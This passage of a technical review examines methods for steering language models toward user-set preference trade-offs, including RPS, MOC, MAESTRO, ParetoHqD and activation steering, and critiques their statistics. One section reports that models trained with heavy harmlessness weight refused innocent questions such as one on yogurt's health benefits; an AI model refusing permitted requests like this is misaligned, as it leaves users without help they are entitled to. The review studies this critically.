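Mao and colleagues tested eight directions between +10° and +45°, all of which reward longer answers and lie outside DPA's training range. To handle such directions, they propose Robust Preference Selection (RPS), which picks five other directions within 30° of the user's. The model writes one answer for each, and the program returns the answer that scores highest under the user's original direction.

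The baseline also writes five answers and selects by the same rule, but it uses the user's direction for all five. Both methods therefore take about five times as much compute as a single answer. In one example, a request for synonyms of "beautiful" at +45°, the baseline gave ten words and a short explanation, while RPS gave a list of 50 and won. That list ended with a remark about the "weightage" of each synonym, which may echo the weights in the prompt.

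GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the DPA model's answers. The table shows how often each judge preferred RPS to the baseline, so 50% means no difference.

| Angle | UltraFeedback: GPT | UltraFeedback: Claude | HelpSteer: GPT | HelpSteer: Claude | HelpSteer2: GPT | HelpSteer2: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 55.1% | 53.4% | 56.1% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| 20° | 53.4% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.0% |
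| 30° | 59.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 58.2% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| 40° | 64.9% | 55.0% | 62.8% | 51.5% | 65.1% | 59.7% |
| 45° | 69.1% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 52.2% | 68.8% | 60.9% |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, RPS's advantage grows with the angle on all three datasets. Claude also preferred RPS overall, but less strongly, although Mao and colleagues write that its verdicts closely track GPT-4o-mini's. Averaged over the eight angles, Claude preferred RPS in 53% to 58% of comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini in about 59%. On HelpSteer, Claude's preference nearly disappears at the widest angles, where RPS should help most.

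The table also can't show how well the DPA model performs on unfamiliar directions. A rising win rate means the gap between two ways of sampling is widening, and the paper gives no absolute score at each angle. No one tested the other end of the range, below −45°, where a user would accept a much less helpful answer to save reading time.

### Why nearby directions might help

The proposed explanation is that the neighbours of an unfamiliar direction are closer to the training data, so the model writes better answers for them. Mao and colleagues support this with a theorem: the best of five answers from the neighbours will, on average, score higher than the best of five from the target. But the theorem assumes that each neighbour already yields better answers than the target, so it doesn't show that they do. It also assumes that an answer's score stays about the same when the direction turns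 slightly. Mao and colleagues checked this for turns of 5° and 10°, but RPS allows turns of up to 30°. In the earlier example, a 30° turn from 15° to 45° raises answer A's score from 95 to 106, a larger difference than its lead over B in helpfulness.

The explanation also fits the angles badly. For a target of +45°, every direction within 30° is at +15° or more, which is outside the training range. Only targets below +30° have neighbours inside the range, and those targets show the smallest gains. A target's neighbours on one side are closer to the range than the target is, but those on the other side are further away.

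Mao and colleagues also applied RPS to Zephyr-β and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no training on numerical directions and so had not been trained on one direction more than another. Zephyr-β gained little, between 2 and 3.5 points on average. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the largest gain in the study on HelpSteer2, where GPT-4o-mini preferred RPS in 52.1% of comparisons at +10° and 94.3% at +45°. At +45° on the other two datasets, the same model reached only 52.4% and 59.8%, so the angle can't be the only cause. The paper does not explain why the datasets differ.

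Variety may explain part of the gain. Five slightly different prompts probably produce a wider range of answers than one prompt used five times, which gives the selection step more to choose from. A control could generate all five answers at 0°, the nearest direction in DPA's training range, and select among them with the user's weights. If the gain comes from using directions familiar from training, this control should do at least as well as RPS. The paper doesn't report it.

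The results also depend on the radius. On HelpSteer2, the DPA model's average win rate was 54.8% with a radius of 20°, 60.8% with 30° and 57.9% with 40°. For Zephyr-β with a radius of 20°, RPS did slightly worse than the baseline, with a 48.5% win rate.

### A possible scoring error and the human votes

Mao and colleagues selected answers with DPA's own reward model, taking its first output as helpfulness and its sixth as verbosity. According to RLHFlow's description of the model, verbosity is the fifth output, and the sixth is UltraFeedback's overall score. If the code matches the paper, both methods chose answers by helpfulness and general quality, not verbosity. The comparison would still be fair, but RPS would have won by finding better answers, not by following an unusual preference more closely. The mistake could also be only in the paper's text, since verbosity is sixth in the list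 of qualities in the reward model's prompt.

Human votes are the most independent evidence available. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared each pair of answers for two of the angles on HelpSteer2, and their majority vote decided each comparison.

| Model | RPS preferred at 20° | RPS preferred at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50.6% | 72.1% |
| Zephyr-β | 52.9% | 50.4% |
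| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.6% | 85.5% |

For the DPA model, people noticed no difference at 20°, where GPT-4o-mini had favoured RPS by 57.8%. At 45°, they favoured RPS even more strongly than the two language models did. Sampling nearby directions seems to improve this model's answers far from its training range.

It is less clear that the improvement lies in following the requested direction. The instructions told workers to judge verbosity by whether the length was appropriate, neither too short nor needlessly long, whereas the reward model's verbosity score keeps rising as answers get longer. Workers who followed these instructions gave little weight to a request for extra length. The workers were also paid one cent per comparison, so they would have had to complete one about every five seconds to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Nobody can read two long answers in that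 time, so some votes may have gone to whichever answer looked longer.

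## MOC and MAESTRO: reinforcement learning over the range of trade-offs

Directional Preference Alignment trains a model to imitate answers selected for a given direction. Two methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning instead. Both train a single model for the whole range of trade-offs. The model writes an answer for a given preference vector, reward models score it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which trains the model to write answers whose rewards match the numbers in the vector. MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, treats the numbers as weights and maximises the weighted total of the rewards.

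### The Pareto front and what linear weights miss

An outcome is on the Pareto front if no objective can improve without another getting worse. *Panacea* (2024), an earlier method, trains one model on randomly drawn preference vectors, aiming to find the right point on this front for each vector.

Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer, with scores for humour and helpfulness of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are on the front, because switching from any one to another lowers at least one score. With a weight of w on humour and 1 − w on helpfulness, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so no weighting selects the third answer. A front with a dent like this is called concave.

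The dent disappears if only average scores count and the model may choose at random. A model that picks between the first two answers with equal probability averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. *Which Preferences to Train On?* relies on this kind of mixing when it discusses how much of the front can be reached with linear weights, but calls it an idealisation for a single network. Mixing also wouldn't suit someone who wants every answer to be fairly funny and fairly useful, because each answer would have only one of those qualities.

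Other rules can select the third answer. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) mentions the ε-constraint method, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above a set minimum. If humour must be at least 0.3, the third answer is the most helpful of those that qualify. The drawback is that someone has to tune this minimum.

### MOC: matching the requested numbers

MOC puts the preference vector p in front of the user's prompt. Its entries are never negative and add up to one. Training maximises

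c₁ (p · J) − c₂ max(0, MSE(R, p) − φ)

The first term is a weighted sum of the usual RLHF objectives J, one for each reward. In the second, R is the list of the model's average rewards, MSE is the mean squared difference between R and p, and φ is a tolerance, set to 0.1. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ add to one, and MOC recomputes them during training. It uses an approximation that takes little compute, based on a rule that finds a step improving both terms whenever one exists.

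For a request of (0.5, 0.5), the answer with scores of (0.4, 0.4) has an MSE of 0.01, which is within the tolerance, while the answer with scores of (1, 0) has an MSE of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.15. The balanced answer wins if c₂ is above 0.4, although its weighted sum is lower. Matching can therefore produce a compromise that weights alone would miss. But the formula applies to average rewards, so the coin-tossing model would match the request exactly.

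He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated fisherman who collects about 100 items in total, however he splits his time between fishing and gathering wood. When the vector is set to 60% wood and 40% fish, MOC collects them in roughly that proportion. A standard method that maximises the weighted sum tends towards a single activity, which He and colleagues count as a failure to follow the vector. But if the numbers are weights, gathering only wood is correct, because it scores 0.6 × 100 = 60, while the 60/40 split scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52.

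A drawback of matching is that the penalty can push a reward down. If a model could reach (0.9, 0.9), a request for (0.5, 0.5) would penalise it for exceeding the targets. MOC's reward scaling makes this more likely. It subtracts the running average from each reward, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1, so an average answer scores 1 and a target of 0.5 is one standard deviation below average. Over the vectors used in training, the targets for each reward average 0.5, while the rescaled rewards average about 1 as long as the running average stays close to the model's current average. If the code follows the formula, the model can't meet all its targets at once, and the penalty probably affects the balance between rewards more than it holds each reward to its target.

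### How well MOC follows a vector

In the main experiments, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to an assistant. Two reward models built on GPT-2 scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and a classifier scored humour. For each pair of objectives, they trained on 11 vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.

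The MOC paper compared its method with three alternatives. MORLHF trains a separate model for each weighting of the objectives. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the requested proportions. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) writes target rewards into the prompt and trains by imitation.

| Method | Hypervolume: humour–helpful | Hypervolume: harmless–helpful | Kendall's tau: humour–helpful | Kendall's tau: harmless–helpful |
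|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RiC | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| MORLHF | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Hypervolume is the area of reward combinations that at least one of a method's settings equals or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. It doesn't depend on which vector produced which result. Kendall's tau measures the ordering, and is 1 if a higher weight on an objective always shifts the balance of rewards towards that objective. The paper says that MOC significantly outperforms every baseline on tau, but MORLHF has the same scores and Rewarded Soups comes close. MOC's clear advantage is in hypervolume. MOC's extra term is meant to control how close the rewards come to the requested numbers, but neither metric measures this.

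An ablation with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, gives some evidence that the matching term helps. Training with the full objective gave a tau of 0.96 and a hypervolume of 10.9. Without the matching term, these fell to 0.56 and 6.3. With the matching term but no reward term, they fell to 0.02 and 1.9.

He and colleagues also tested vectors that were not used in training, in four random groups for each pair of objectives. MOC ordered all eight groups perfectly, while RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1. But training covered both extremes in steps of 0.1, so every new vector's weights were within 0.05 of those of a training vector, and He and colleagues therefore describe this as a test of interpolation. The groups seem to have been small, since the reported tau values are consistent with five vectors per group.

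Control was weaker with three objectives. On 11 combinations of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, MOC's tau averaged 0.66, compared with 0.33 for RiC. Helpfulness was the hardest to control, with a tau of 0.51.

The sample answers show why these scores should be read with some caution. One question asks how to get close to a crocodile. With all the weight on humour, the model recommends a really big hat. With all the weight on helpfulness, it suggests approaching slowly or distracting the animal with food, which is dangerous advice. With equal weights, it mentions enchantments and leather armour. The model was evaluated with the same reward models used to train it, and no people rated its answers.

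### MAESTRO: training on the preferences served worst

MAESTRO writes the vector as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The reward is the weighted sum w · r, with no target to match, so improving either objective never lowers the reward.

Its main addition concerns which vectors to train on. A model trained on vectors from a fixed distribution can do well on average while neglecting a few difficult trade-offs. MAESTRO therefore makes the distribution an opponent of the model:

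max over the model, min over α, of the average of w · r(w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here r(w) is the model's average reward vector when its prompt contains w. A Dirichlet distribution generates weights that add up to one, and its parameters α control where they fall. With α = (5, 5) most vectors are near equal weights, and with (0.5, 0.5) most are near the extremes. Each round of training has four steps:

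1. The program draws eight vectors from the current distribution, and the model writes an answer for each.
2. On each objective, every answer gets a score based on how it compares with the other seven. The program adds these scores using the answer's own weights.
3. The program adjusts α so that vectors with low totals become more likely.
4. The model trains on 64 prompts with vectors from the new distribution, using the original rewards.

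The comparison in step 2 stops an objective from dominating the choice of vectors just because its numbers are larger. The paper describes the resulting update as a heuristic rather than an exact step on the formula.

The opponent looks for vectors where the model's total is low, but a low total doesn't always mean the model could improve. If the only options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a perfect model scores 1 at the extremes and 0.5 at equal weights, so it appears to do badly at equal weights even though no higher total is possible there. The gap between the model's total and the best achievable total for each vector would be a more direct criterion, but calculating it requires knowing the best total.

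The opponent still seems useful in practice. On HH-RLHF, training with α fixed at (5, 5) gave the best results of three fixed choices for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for the trade-off between humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest gain on the first pair and a much larger one on the second. None of the paper's figures shows how α changed during training, so it's unclear which values of α produced the gains.

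The main quantitative results are averages over five runs on BeaverTails, a dataset of largely harmful prompts, again with Llama-2-7B. "Worst" is the lowest weighted reward across the vectors tested. The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness. Bone Soups is a version of Rewarded Soups that merges models trained on mixed objectives.

| Method | Hypervolume: harmless–helpful | Worst: harmless–helpful | Hypervolume: humour–helpful | Worst: humour–helpful | GPU hours |
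|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 0.76 | 8.9 | 1.08 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.5 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 0.67 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.8 | 0.29 | 5.5 | 0.35 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.7 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 0.20 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 6.6 | 0.02 | 4.5 | −0.05 | 20.12 |

MORLHF needed 101.94 GPU hours for 11 models, and the paper reports that MAESTRO matched or exceeded its performance. MOC also beat MORLHF on hypervolume. With enough training, a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well at that weighting as a shared model, so both comparisons suggest that the separate models could have improved with more training.

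MAESTRO's lead was smaller on summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. Its hypervolume was 1.478, against 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two rewards conflict only weakly, with a rank correlation across answers of −0.19, compared with −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. When the researchers replaced the summary reward with one from another model, MAESTRO gave nearly the same summaries at every weighting, because there was little to trade off between the objectives.

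*Which Preferences to Train On?* cites MOC but does not test it, and the two papers' hypervolumes aren't comparable because they depend on the reference point. MAESTRO shows that weighted sums alone can produce good control, but it covered less of the front without its descriptions of the objectives. The weak control in He and colleagues' ablation may therefore be partly due to giving the model only numbers.

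### Other scorers and another pair of objectives

The MAESTRO team rescored the existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while RiC fell far behind, which suggests that RiC had overfitted to the reward models it was trained on. This is stronger evidence of quality than He and colleagues provide, though it still relies on automatic judges.

The new scorers also showed a fault in the harmlessness reward. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward favoured these refusals, but the new scorer penalised them. A user who asked such a model to "be 100% harmless" would get whatever the reward model scored as most harmless, including needless refusals. MOC used the same kind of reward models on the same dataset, so its harmlessness results may have this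 problem too.

The researchers also tested MAESTRO models on pairs of objectives not used in their training. They prompted a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness, and a model trained on humour and helpfulness to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. Across the weightings, these models' rewards covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. The researchers conclude that MAESTRO learns a general ability to act on a stated preference.

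But both pairs include helpfulness. The prompt describes helpful answers as thorough and detailed, while humour means brief, casual replies, which the humour classifier also favours. A model would therefore appear to transfer even if it had learned only to write less when the helpfulness percentage is low. Testing it on two new objectives would distinguish actual transfer from this change in length.

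### Two gaps and a ray in reward space

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, identifies two obstacles to this kind of control on a task that trades helpfulness against harmlessness. The "optimization gap" arises because training steps for different preferences conflict. On a question about hunting, for example, the reward for a user who favours helpfulness makes a detailed answer more likely, while the reward for a cautious user makes it less likely, and both change the same parameters. The paper reports that such conflicts fragment the model's behaviour across preferences. The "geometric gap" is the problem of the unreachable (0.4, 0.4) answer.

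The workshop paper finds that fixing only one gap is not enough in its setting. It proposes combining meta-learning, which generally means training a model to adapt quickly to new tasks, with a way of combining rewards that accounts for the shape of the front. MOC also has a component for each gap. Its changing coefficients reduce conflict between its two training terms, and its target can favour a balanced answer. MAESTRO changes which preferences the model trains on but keeps the linear weights, so the geometric gap remains.

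*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a preference as a direction in the space of rewards. If each reward runs from 0 to 1, the direction is a ray that starts at the ideal point (1, 1) and passes through the preference vector. For equal weights, the ray passes through (0.5, 0.5) and then (0.4, 0.4), so it includes the answer that no weighting could select. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), answers on the ray fall short of the ideal by 0.3 on the first objective for every 0.7 on the second.

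ParetoHqD first selects the answers in the dataset that are on or near the Pareto front. For each preference, it fine-tunes a copy of Llama-2-7B on the 100 answers closest to that preference's ray. A second round adds 50 of the answers that the fine-tuned models generate. On HH-RLHF, ParetoHqD reached a hypervolume of 0.75 using 56 GPU hours, while RiC reached 0.63 using 132.

Gu and colleagues tested the geometric claim by building a subset of HH-RLHF with a dent in its front. Selecting answers by weighted sum produced no training examples from the dent, while selecting by distance to the ray did. Averaging can't remove this dent because each point is an individual answer. They had to construct the subset because the original data had a convex front, so the test shows that rays work when the front has a dent but doesn't show that dents are common.

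Gu and colleagues also credit rays with preventing degenerate text, meaning repeated phrases or answers of fewer than five words. 7% of ParetoHqD's answers were degenerate, compared with 42% of RiC's. But when they chose the 100 training answers by weighted sum instead, the rate in the first round was 6.7%, compared with 6.1% with the ray. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a small set of good answers.

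ParetoHqD needs a separate model for every preference, 11 in the main experiment. Each model takes only about half a GPU hour to fine-tune, but a user can't move smoothly between trade-offs by changing numbers in a prompt.

### Only objectives with a reward model

In all these methods, someone has to choose the objectives and supply a reward model for each one before training starts. A user can change the balance between harmlessness and humour, but can't add a new objective such as rigour or warmth. A user could write "Be 30% nostalgic" in MAESTRO's prompt, since it is ordinary text, but the model would not have been trained with a reward for nostalgia. The directions that Decomposed Reward Models find in preference data could supply more rewards, but someone would have to name them before users could ask for them.

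The numbers a user sets are also hard to interpret. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) asks what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. In MOC, 0.6 is a target on a scale that depends on the running average of the rewards. In MAESTRO, as in DPA, the effect of a weight also depends on how much the corresponding score varies between answers. Because the weights can't be negative, a user can give humour zero weight but can't ask the model to avoid it.

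## Adding preference directions to a model's activations

MOC and MAESTRO put the user's preference in the prompt and train the model to follow it. Activation steering instead adds a vector of a few thousand numbers to the model's activations while it generates text. The vector replaces a training run, and a user can change its strength from one reply to the next.

### Making the vector and adding it

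As a language model processes text, it keeps a vector h for each token, and every layer adds its own contribution to h. Steering adds one more at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The program usually repeats the addition at every token the model writes. A negative α steers the model in the opposite direction, so the same vector can serve a user who wants luxury and one who wants a bargain.

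To find v, researchers usually run the model on two sets of example texts, one with the desired quality and one without. The simplest choice of v is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Another is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to tell the sets apart.

Choosing a layer takes some trial and error. Song, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* that many methods search every layer and every attention head for the place where the two sets separate best. Their own method uses one fixed early layer. They also object that most steering research considers only two opposite options, such as truthful and untruthful, whereas a user's favourite style is usually one of many.

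### One gradient step as a steering vector

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) state in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that each training step of preference learning is equivalent to steering with a strength equal to the learning rate.

The simplest case shows why. Suppose both answers are one token long, and let h be the activation at the last layer. The model gives each possible token t a score of u_t · h, where u_t is a fixed vector for that token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If people preferred token a to token b, a Bradley-Terry loss on the two log-probabilities is

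−log σ((u_a − u_b) · h),

because the softmax's normalising terms cancel. One gradient step on h with learning rate η gives

h ← h + η(1 − s)(u_a − u_b),

where s is the probability that the loss currently assigns to the recorded choice. This is the steering formula, with α = η and v = (1 − s)(u_a − u_b).

Training changes parameters, though, not h itself. The match stays exact if the only trainable parameter is a bias, a vector that the layer adds to every activation. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) likewise compares steering vectors to BitFit, which fine-tunes only a model's bias terms. If training changes a weight matrix instead, a step on one example has more effect on similar inputs, while a steering vector shifts every input's activation equally.

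The equivalence also holds for only one step. The gradient changes after that step, so steering at ten times the strength is not the same as training for ten steps. Here v is a gradient, so the result doesn't automatically extend to mean differences or probe weights.

### Why weak steering is cheap

Wolf and colleagues also explain why a moderate α can work well. They measure behaviour by B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. If B₀ is the value without steering, their first theorem gives

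B ≥ tanh(cα + arctanh B₀),

where c is a constant. Unless the model starts out almost entirely misaligned, this lower bound rises roughly in a straight line at first. Their second theorem concerns the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly, and its upper bound falls with the square of α. Doubling a small α should therefore about double the benefit but quadruple the damage.

Both results depend on strong assumptions. The first assumes that the steering vector's effect at the last layer cleanly separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, which is much of what a user would want to establish. The second treats the effect on unrelated questions as random noise. Its bound also starts above the model's real accuracy, so it can't prove that weak steering does any harm.

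The measurements support the general picture, though the theory seems to predict the shape of the curve better than its scale. In Wolf and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn B from negative to positive for each behaviour, with a fairly small loss on multiple-choice questions. But fitting the curves gave values of c between 0.5 and 3, while measuring the vectors' effect on the last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4.

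### Steerable Chatbots: sliders for cost and cuisine

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) let users control α directly in a chatbot for everyday planning, such as choosing gifts, restaurants and holidays. They fixed five dimensions in advance: cost (budget to luxury), ambiance (touristy to hipster), age (children to adults), time (evening to morning) and cuisine (Asian to American).

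The researchers built the vectors from sample suggestions written by GPT-4o, 50 to 80 for each end of each dimension, and used no human choices. They trained a probe on the suggestions at every layer, then added its weights to the model's activations at the layers where the probe was most accurate. They also tried mean differences and PCA, but chose the probe for all five models. Sadeghi and Becker, however, found that vectors close to the plain mean difference steered best. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because with so few examples and thousands of numbers per activation, a probe with a penalty on its weights can end up close to the mean difference.

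The first test used 30 real questions and five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters. A reply counted as luxurious if its embedding was closer to Yelp reviews of expensive places than to reviews of cheap ones. On this measure, the expressed preference followed α in every model. Two models produced good text only when α was between −10 and 10, while the other three did so across the full range tested, −30 to 30. The measure may reflect vocabulary as much as advice, since a reply could describe an ordinary tent in lavish terms.

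The researchers then added a preference to the question itself, such as "I am an early riser". Adding a preference about cost made a statistically significant difference in only one model, Gemma-2-9B, so they chose it for the user study. With the other models, a user who had set the slider to budget might have struggled to get a luxury suggestion by typing a request for one.

Bo and colleagues tested only one combination, cuisine with age, which they picked because those two dimensions overlapped least. Adding both vectors moved both measures as expected, with a slightly narrower range at the extremes. Combining many vectors, including ones that overlap, is a harder test. One sample reply also shows a risk of steering content. Steered towards American food and adult company, Mistral-7B recommended The Slanted Door, a Vietnamese restaurant in San Francisco, for its "contemporary American dishes".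 A model of this size could have made the mistake without steering, but a vector that pushes every sentence towards American food makes it more likely.

### Fourteen people and four interfaces

Fourteen people in the United States and Canada tried four versions of the chatbot, each on a different planning task:

- Prompt: an ordinary chat without steering.
- Select: a slider from −100 to 100, which users could move at any time.
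- Calibrate: two or three rounds of choosing between replies written at different strengths, before the chat began.
- Learn: a program that inferred the strength from users' messages, such as a complaint that the gifts were too expensive.

Participants had rated their preferences from 1 to 10 beforehand. The table compares those ratings with the replies and with the final strength from each interface.

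| Interface | Correlation: strength and replies | Correlation: self-rating and replies | Strength on the right side of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | none applied | 0.11 | none applied |
| Select | 0.54 | 0.46 | 86% |
| Calibrate | 0.04 | 0.59 | 86% |
| Learn | 0.40 | 0.26 | 57% |

The replies matched people's preferences best with Calibrate, but the steering strength there was almost unrelated to the replies. The researchers suggest that people typed corrections when their calibration went wrong. One participant, for example, ended up with a strong budget setting and kept asking for designer options. But if typing produced the match, replies in the ordinary chat should have matched people's preferences well too.

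The most likely explanation is noise. The study reports p < 0.001 for Select's correlation of 0.46, but with 14 independent observations, p would be about 0.10. The calculation must have counted each turn of a conversation as an independent observation, although turns in the same conversation share a person, task and slider setting.

On average, participants did not rate any steered version significantly higher than the ordinary chat for satisfaction, control or likelihood of using it again. They did expect the steered versions to remember their preferences better, but the study didn't test whether they would. Bo and colleagues report that every participant rated a steered version highest for likelihood of use. This contradicts the figures from their own test, which are consistent with nine people preferring their favourite steered version to the ordinary chat, three preferring the ordinary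 chat, and two rating them equally.

The interviews are more informative. Some participants wanted the slider because it gave them control, while others preferred a system that learned their preferences from conversation. One felt judged when the chatbot displayed a preference it had inferred, and another wanted to be able to edit such inferences. One participant also doubted that the chatbot's version of a labelled quality matched their own. Two of the 14 set the slider opposite to their questionnaire answer, which suggests that the doubt was justified. The researchers describe the ordinary chat as a relatively weak baseline because it didn't help people state what they wanted.

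### Vectors from PRISM choices

*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, builds a steering vector from recorded human choices rather than invented examples. It runs Llama-3.1-8B on 200 preference pairs from PRISM, once with each prompt's preferred answer and once with its rejected answer, and takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It adds the resulting population vector to the model's activations at layers 16 to 22.

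The target is a level of toxicity. Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rates each new answer for toxicity, profanity and identity attacks. The error is the average distance between these ratings and the ratings of the answer the PRISM user preferred.

| Strength α | Average error | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0215 | | |
| 0.3 | 0.0148 | −31% | 0.094 |
| 0.6 | 0.0164 | −24% | 0.007 |
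| 1.0 | 0.0183 | −15% | 0.113 |
| 1.5 | 0.0189 | −12% | 0.686 |
| 2.0 | 0.0199 | −8% | 0.530 |

The 24–31% improvement covers all 100 test prompts, although the abstract attributes it to the hardest categories. At a strength of 0.3, the error fell by 32% on borderline harmful prompts and by 52% on sensitive but safe ones. It barely changed on harmless factual requests and rose by 4% on requests whose safety depends on context.

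Text quality stayed good at strengths of 0.3 and 0.6 but fell sharply at higher ones. Perplexity rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, where the model kept repeating itself. Diaconescu attributes this to the model processing its own steered activations again at each new token, which makes the disturbance build up. Even at 2.0, the error was lower than without steering because repetitive nonsense is rarely toxic, so the error is a poor guide unless one also checks the text.

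Diaconescu argues that the vector is selective, because a general toxicity reducer would have lowered the error equally everywhere. But the error on harmless requests was only 0.005 to begin with, so there was almost nothing to reduce. The thesis's examples are also consistent with a general reducer. Steering lowered toxicity towards the target on a question about religious wars, but it also lowered toxicity further below the target on assisted suicide, where the user had preferred a more forthright answer.

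The statistical evidence is also weaker than the thesis claims. The strongest result, at strength 0.6, remains significant after correcting for the five strengths tested. The thesis says it also remains significant after correcting for all 13 configurations, but that would require a p-value of at most 0.0038.

### Individual users on PRISM

To personalise the steering, Diaconescu makes four vectors, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, and combines them using weights specific to each user. One set of weights is based on how toxic the answers a user rated low were, and these weights are positive and add up to one. The other set, called ideal-point weights, comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 26,762 PRISM choices and can be negative.

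The thesis then measures how often steering raises the log-probability of a user's preferred answer more than it raises that of the rejected answer. Chance is 50%, and the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points.

| Vector | Preferred answer gained more |
|---|---|
| Population vector | 54.3% |
| Ideal-point weights | 55.3% |
| Weights from low-rated answers | 59.9% |

Only the last figure is clearly above chance, and it is the best result from a range of steering strengths. The differences between the rows are within sampling error. Diaconescu also fitted the ideal-point weights to the complete record of choices, which presumably included the test choices, so even 55.3% may be too high.

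The results also don't show that the weights capture anything personal. The thesis reports no comparison in which each user receives another user's weights. Eldagla and colleagues ran that test on the same dataset and found no personal signal. The ideal-point combinations of the four vectors have an average length of only 0.059. Four unit vectors at right angles can't produce a combination shorter than 0.5 if the absolute values of their weights add up to one. So if the thesis describes the procedure correctly, the vectors must overlap heavily, and positive weights would give every user nearly the same vector.

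The thesis is one student's project on one model. It reports its limits, including a sign error that made the first ideal-point weights meaningless. It provides reasonable evidence that a vector derived from PRISM choices can lower toxicity when applied at a modest strength, but weak evidence for personalisation.

### DSPA: different features for different prompts

A fixed vector applies the same push whatever the prompt. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) choose what to change according to the prompt. Like Movva and colleagues, they use sparse autoencoder features, but theirs come from the activations of the model that writes the reply. They use one autoencoder to read the prompt at an early layer and another to edit the reply at a late layer.

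The preparation takes no gradient-based training. For each preference pair, the program notes which features are unusually common in the prompt. It also computes how much more often each reply feature is active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. Averaging these differences gives a table that links prompt features to reply features. When a new prompt arrives, DSPA works as follows:

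1. It finds the 32 features that are active on the largest share of the prompt's tokens.
2. It adds up their rows in the table and picks the 16 reply features most associated with rejected answers.
3. At each token of the reply, it lowers those of the 16 that are active, by 0.2 times the strongest feature's value, but never below zero.

DSPA thus mostly removes features associated with rejected answers. Adding features associated with preferred answers gave poor results by itself. The preferences are mostly GPT-4's rather than people's, because the pairs come from UltraFeedback.

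The table compares DSPA with DPO on the same data and with an instruction placed before the prompt. Language models judged both benchmarks, and higher scores are better.

| Method | MT-Bench: Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval: Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 | 19.30 | 20.00 | 17.83 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 | 15.82 | 17.39 | 24.60 |
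| Instruction | 3.84 | 4.60 | 3.88 | 15.28 | 22.51 | 11.74 |
| Unsteered model | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 17.54 | 21.12 | 13.47 |

DSPA improves on the unsteered model in five of the six columns. Editing the same features for every prompt gave lower scores than the unsteered model in every column, so adapting the edits to the prompt evidently matters. DPO is far better on Qwen3-8B, and Wedgwood and colleagues say that more tuning might have improved DPO's other scores.

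With only 250 preference pairs, DSPA scored 4.82 and 4.69 on MT-Bench with the two larger models, ahead of DPO. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 3.95, barely above the unsteered model. RAHF-SCIT, which fine-tunes the model and uses more compute, beat DSPA on AlpacaEval with all three models.

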